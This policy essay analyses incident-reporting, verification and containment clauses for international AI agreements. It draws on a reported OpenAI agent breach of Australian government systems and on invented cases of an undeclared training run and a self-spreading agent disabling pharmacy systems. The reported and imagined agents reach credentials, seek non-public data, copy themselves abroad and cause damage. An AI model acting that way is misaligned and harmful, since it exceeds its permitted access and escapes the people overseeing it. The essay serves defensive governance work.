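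The best reply is to add a duty to warn. Each party would require its developers to report an incident within 24 hours of discovering it, and would then have 24 more hours to tell any other affected party. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, Australia would have heard by 14 August, 27 days earlier than it did. The warning should go to each party's 24-hour contact point, since an e-mail to a public inbox can go unread, as happened here.

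OpenAI said it had spent the weeks before its e-mail "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. The wait did not make the first message reliable. The e-mail said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but the company's public account 19 days later listed credentials among the things the model had reached. The government's early statements were not entirely reliable either. Marles described the agent's dealings with three other public bodies as normal, but Information Age later reported that the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. A duty to warn should therefore require early facts and allow for corrections. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, came to the same view, telling a parliamentary hearing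 on 6 October that it is "better to inform, even with partial information".

Australia has chosen to seek reports from the companies directly. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes an official review's recommendation that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and went a little further, saying that companies would have to report. He plans to introduce the law in 2027 and create a regulator that can impose penalties. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* adds that companies reporting on time can expect some protection from penalties, but the length of the reporting period is still unclear. Such a law could work without Washington's help if a company wants to do business in Australia. A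 country with a smaller market would have less leverage and would still need the developer's home government to pass on a warning.

None of this helps with an incident that the developer has not noticed. About 54 of the 83 days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, and a reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened that delay. OpenAI also did not know about the much larger attack on Hugging Face until a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, and that this had let it warn the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. An agreement could require such monitoring. It should also require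 developers to keep their logs for about a year, because under the model clause the duty to preserve them would have begun only when Australia made its request, three months after the breach. But a company would still have no duty to report a breach it had not discovered, and outsiders would depend largely on its word for the date of discovery.

### An undeclared training run

In this invented case, countries A and B have agreed to declare any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations before starting it. At the speed that Scher and colleagues estimate for Nvidia's H100 chips, a run of that size would take about 1.12 million chip-days, or 56 days on 20,000 chips.

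- 1 March 2028: B starts a run on 20,000 chips without declaring it. If nothing interrupts the run, it will pass the limit on 26 April.
- 20 March: A, which has satellite pictures of the site and an informant inside the company, sends a request.
- 21 March: B must have paused the run by now.
- 22 March: B gives its first facts. It says that the site is only answering customers' queries with an existing model.
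- 30 March: B gives its full explanation. A does not believe it and refers the matter to the experts.
- 4 April: the pause ends, unless the experts' chair finds that the danger continues.
- 29 April: the experts' report is due.

If B respects the pause and then resumes training, it will pass the limit on 10 May, 11 days after the report. Without the pause, it would have passed the limit three days before the report. A therefore depends heavily on the pause, which B has an obvious excuse to ignore because it says there is no training to pause. The chair may also have only two days to decide whether to prolong the pause, because the two sides may need until 2 April to appoint the experts. The clause should keep the pause in force until the chair has had at least a week to decide.

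*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a technique that could deal with B's excuse. An operator sharply limits the data that can pass between small groups of chips, for example groups of 128. Each group can still answer customers' queries, but the groups can no longer train a large model together efficiently. If B is telling the truth, it loses little by accepting this limit for a few weeks. But A would need someone on site to check, and the clause does not let the experts in until after the tenth day.

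Proof is the harder problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper not yet formally peer reviewed, divides it into two parts. A has to know that B's declared computing was what B said it was, and that B has no undeclared computing.

For the declared part, Scher and Thiergart suggest what they call compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, lets others verify the register, and then argues that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. How much it must account for depends on the limit. In a 90-day quarter, B's 20,000 chips provide 1.8 million chip-days:

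| Limit in operations | Chip-days needed to reach the limit | Share of the site's quarter | What B must account for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 1,120,000 | 62% | More than 38% |
| 10²⁵ | 112,000 | 6.2% | About 94% |
| 10²⁴ | 11,200 | 0.6% | More than 99% |

At the highest of these limits, B can clear itself with fairly rough records. At 10²⁴, the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, ordinary gaps in the register could be large enough to hide a violation. A strict limit therefore requires much better measurement than a loose one.

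Baker and colleagues list six kinds of evidence, each of which they think could eventually verify compliance by itself:

- records that security features inside the chips produce;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure things such as power use;
- whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

The first three are the most promising for a register but the least ready. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them until research and infrastructure improve substantially. These three would also have to be in place before the dispute, because a sensor fitted on 21 March cannot measure what the chips did on 10 March. Whistleblowing and interviews need little new technology, but their value depends on how many people know about the run and how loyal they are. Scher and Thiergart say most technical methods need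 years of development, but they argue that physical inspections can often substitute for them.

B could prove a good deal without revealing its models. The two sides could rerun a sample of the work in the register in a small data centre that both trust not to leak. If the results match, the chips probably did what B claimed, and A never sees the code. No such centre exists yet, and Scher and Thiergart call this requirement "a tall order". Until one does, the parties would have to rely on supervised inspection of the logs, the cruder method in the model clause.

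A also has to protect its informant, whom B may identify if A describes the run in detail. A could instead cite a satellite picture of the site, which reveals less, and use its ten questions to ask about things the informant has already described, such as the number of chips in use on a certain day. If B answered falsely, A would know that B was lying but would not convince a third country, which would have to take A's word for the true answer. The United States had a similar problem with Russia's cruise missile. A is better off if the evidence comes from B's own register, because then it does not have to reveal its sources to anyone.

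Even a perfect register would not settle this case in March, because the run has used only about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations on the day A asks. B could admit to the run and say it always meant to stop below the limit. The parties should set the threshold for declaring a run well below the size that worries them, so that an undeclared run is a breach long before it becomes dangerous. They should also agree in advance that whoever owns the chips has to account for them. The experts could then report that B had explained, say, 30 percent of the site's capacity when it needed to explain 38 percent, without saying what the rest was for.

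This works only for chips that A knows about. Scher and Thiergart think following chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for hidden data centres, partly because several smaller sites can carry out one run together. But a country that bought or smuggled chips before the tracking began could still have unlisted ones. Even if the experts cleared the declared site completely, A could reasonably go on suspecting B.

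### Damage within six hours

Suppose A and B have adopted Article XI of the draft by Scher and colleagues, which allows five days for an answer. At 2 a.m. on 3 May 2028, an AI agent operated by a company in B disables the ordering system of a pharmacy in A. The agent then spreads, and the number of disabled systems doubles every half hour.

| Time | Event | Pharmacies affected |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May, 2 a.m. | The first system fails | 1 |
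| 4 a.m. | A's cyber security centre notices a pattern | 16 |
| 5 a.m. | A traces the agent to servers in B and sends a request | 64 |
| 6 a.m. | The earliest time at which B could realistically shut the servers | 256 |
| 8 a.m. | The agent has disabled every system it can reach | 4,096 |
| 4 May, 5 p.m. | B's acknowledgement is due | 4,096 |
| 8 May, 5 a.m. | B's clarification is due | 4,096 |

The numbers are made up, but official warnings suggest the pace is plausible. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* quotes Australian government advice that advanced AI is cutting the time between finding a software flaw and exploiting it from days to hours. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, put the current figure at about ten hours, according to Head Topics.

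The model clause would not have protected the pharmacies either. It gives B six hours, until 11 a.m., to acknowledge the request and 24 hours to stop any continuing harm, but by then there would be none left to stop. Shorter deadlines for answers would not help much, because B probably does not know the answers at 5 a.m., and the company's engineers may need days to find out why the agent did this.

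Containment therefore has to come before consultation. B can disconnect a server without knowing whose fault the damage is or whether it was deliberate. Containment is also more urgent. An explanation is worth nearly as much on Friday as on Wednesday, but if B shuts down the servers at 6 a.m. instead of 8 a.m., only a sixteenth as many pharmacies go down. The clause should require B to act as soon as it receives a credible warning and to explain afterwards, so the duty officer at the contact point needs the authority to order a shutdown. The model clause requires this authority only of the official who attends the meeting, up to three days later.

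A need not wait for B at all. It can disconnect its pharmacies, or block all traffic from the company that hosts the servers. The trouble is that B may not know why A is doing this. Several protective steps look like something worse:

- If A blocks a large hosting company, thousands of unrelated businesses in B lose customers. B could take this for a trade sanction.
- If A breaks into the servers in B to disable the agent itself, B will see a foreign government attacking machines on its territory, and it may not notice that A touched only one program.
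- If B wipes the servers to stop the agent quickly, A may conclude that B is destroying evidence.
- If B's ministries go offline as a precaution, A's armed forces may think that B is preparing for a fight it has started.

The risk is greater while neither side knows whether the agent escaped or attacked on orders. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security agency, warned about both state-sponsored hackers and unintended actions by AI agents in its 2026 threat report, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of 'unprecedented' AI threat*.

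The model clause makes one of these misreadings more likely. It restricts A's countermeasures and shields B's interim measures, but does not mention anything A does to protect itself. B could complain that A broke the clause by blocking its hosting company on the first morning. A better text would list the protective steps any party may take on its own territory, such as blocking connections and closing accounts, and state that these are neither countermeasures nor an accusation. A party taking one would immediately tell the other what it had blocked and why, and would lift the block after 24 hours unless it could show the danger remained. The text would not permit either party to enter the other's machines without consent. A party shutting down a server would copy its contents first if this took minutes, but not if it took hours.

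Parts of this problem have no obvious answer. By 5 a.m. the agent may have copied itself to rented machines in five other countries, some of them outside the agreement. The duty officer in B will have to decide on very little evidence. An attacker could also forge a warning to make B shut down something it needs, such as a hospital's servers. Secure channels and rehearsed code words reduce that risk but take time to use. If the agent belongs to B's armed forces and is doing what they wanted, the duty officer will not stop it, and A will have to rely on its own defences.

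### Refusing to attend and playing for time

All three cases assume that the accused government takes part. It can simply stay away, as Russia did from the New START commission.

Baker and colleagues mention two ways of treating a party that refuses to cooperate with verification. The other parties can presume that it is hiding a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or the agreement can make the refusal itself a procedural violation. The presumption is easy to abuse. One government could ask to inspect a rival's most secret military site, knowing that the rival would refuse, and then present the refusal as an admission of guilt. A government can also have honest reasons for refusing, including a well-founded suspicion that its rival wants to learn how its systems work.

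The model clause roughly follows the second course. If B ignores the request, A is free to respond without waiting for the experts. Missing the deadline is also a breach that A can prove very easily. In the training case, A could base its whole public complaint on that breach and never mention the informant. Whether this deters B depends on what B expects to lose. In the deterrence model, a missed deadline makes a response more likely but no more harmful to B, and B may think that a very capable model is worth some condemnation and a few lost benefits.

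A government that stalls is harder to deal with than one that refuses outright, because it can keep its protection throughout. B might acknowledge the request in five hours, send a delegation, and deliver 3,000 pages of logs on the tenth day. The experts would then need most of their 30 days. Because B's pause lasts only 14 days, it could train for about 25 of the 40 days between the request and the report, nearly half of the 56 days its training run needs.

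The clause can make this less rewarding. The chair could decide, within three days of the full explanation, whether B had really answered the ten questions, and B would lose its protection from countermeasures if it had not. Any chips B had failed to account for could also stay paused until the report. An innocent B would then lose up to 39 days of training on those chips, so A should not be able to demand an extended pause often. A reasonable limit would be one a year for each accuser, with another allowed only if the experts had found the last accusation correct.

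Each question A asks in the talks also shows B what A has noticed, and this advantage is harder to take away. If A asks about one building, B can guess that A has not noticed the others and move its next run to one of them. A can ask for all the records first and keep its precise questions for later, but it has to give some reason for the request, and an alert opponent will learn from that too.
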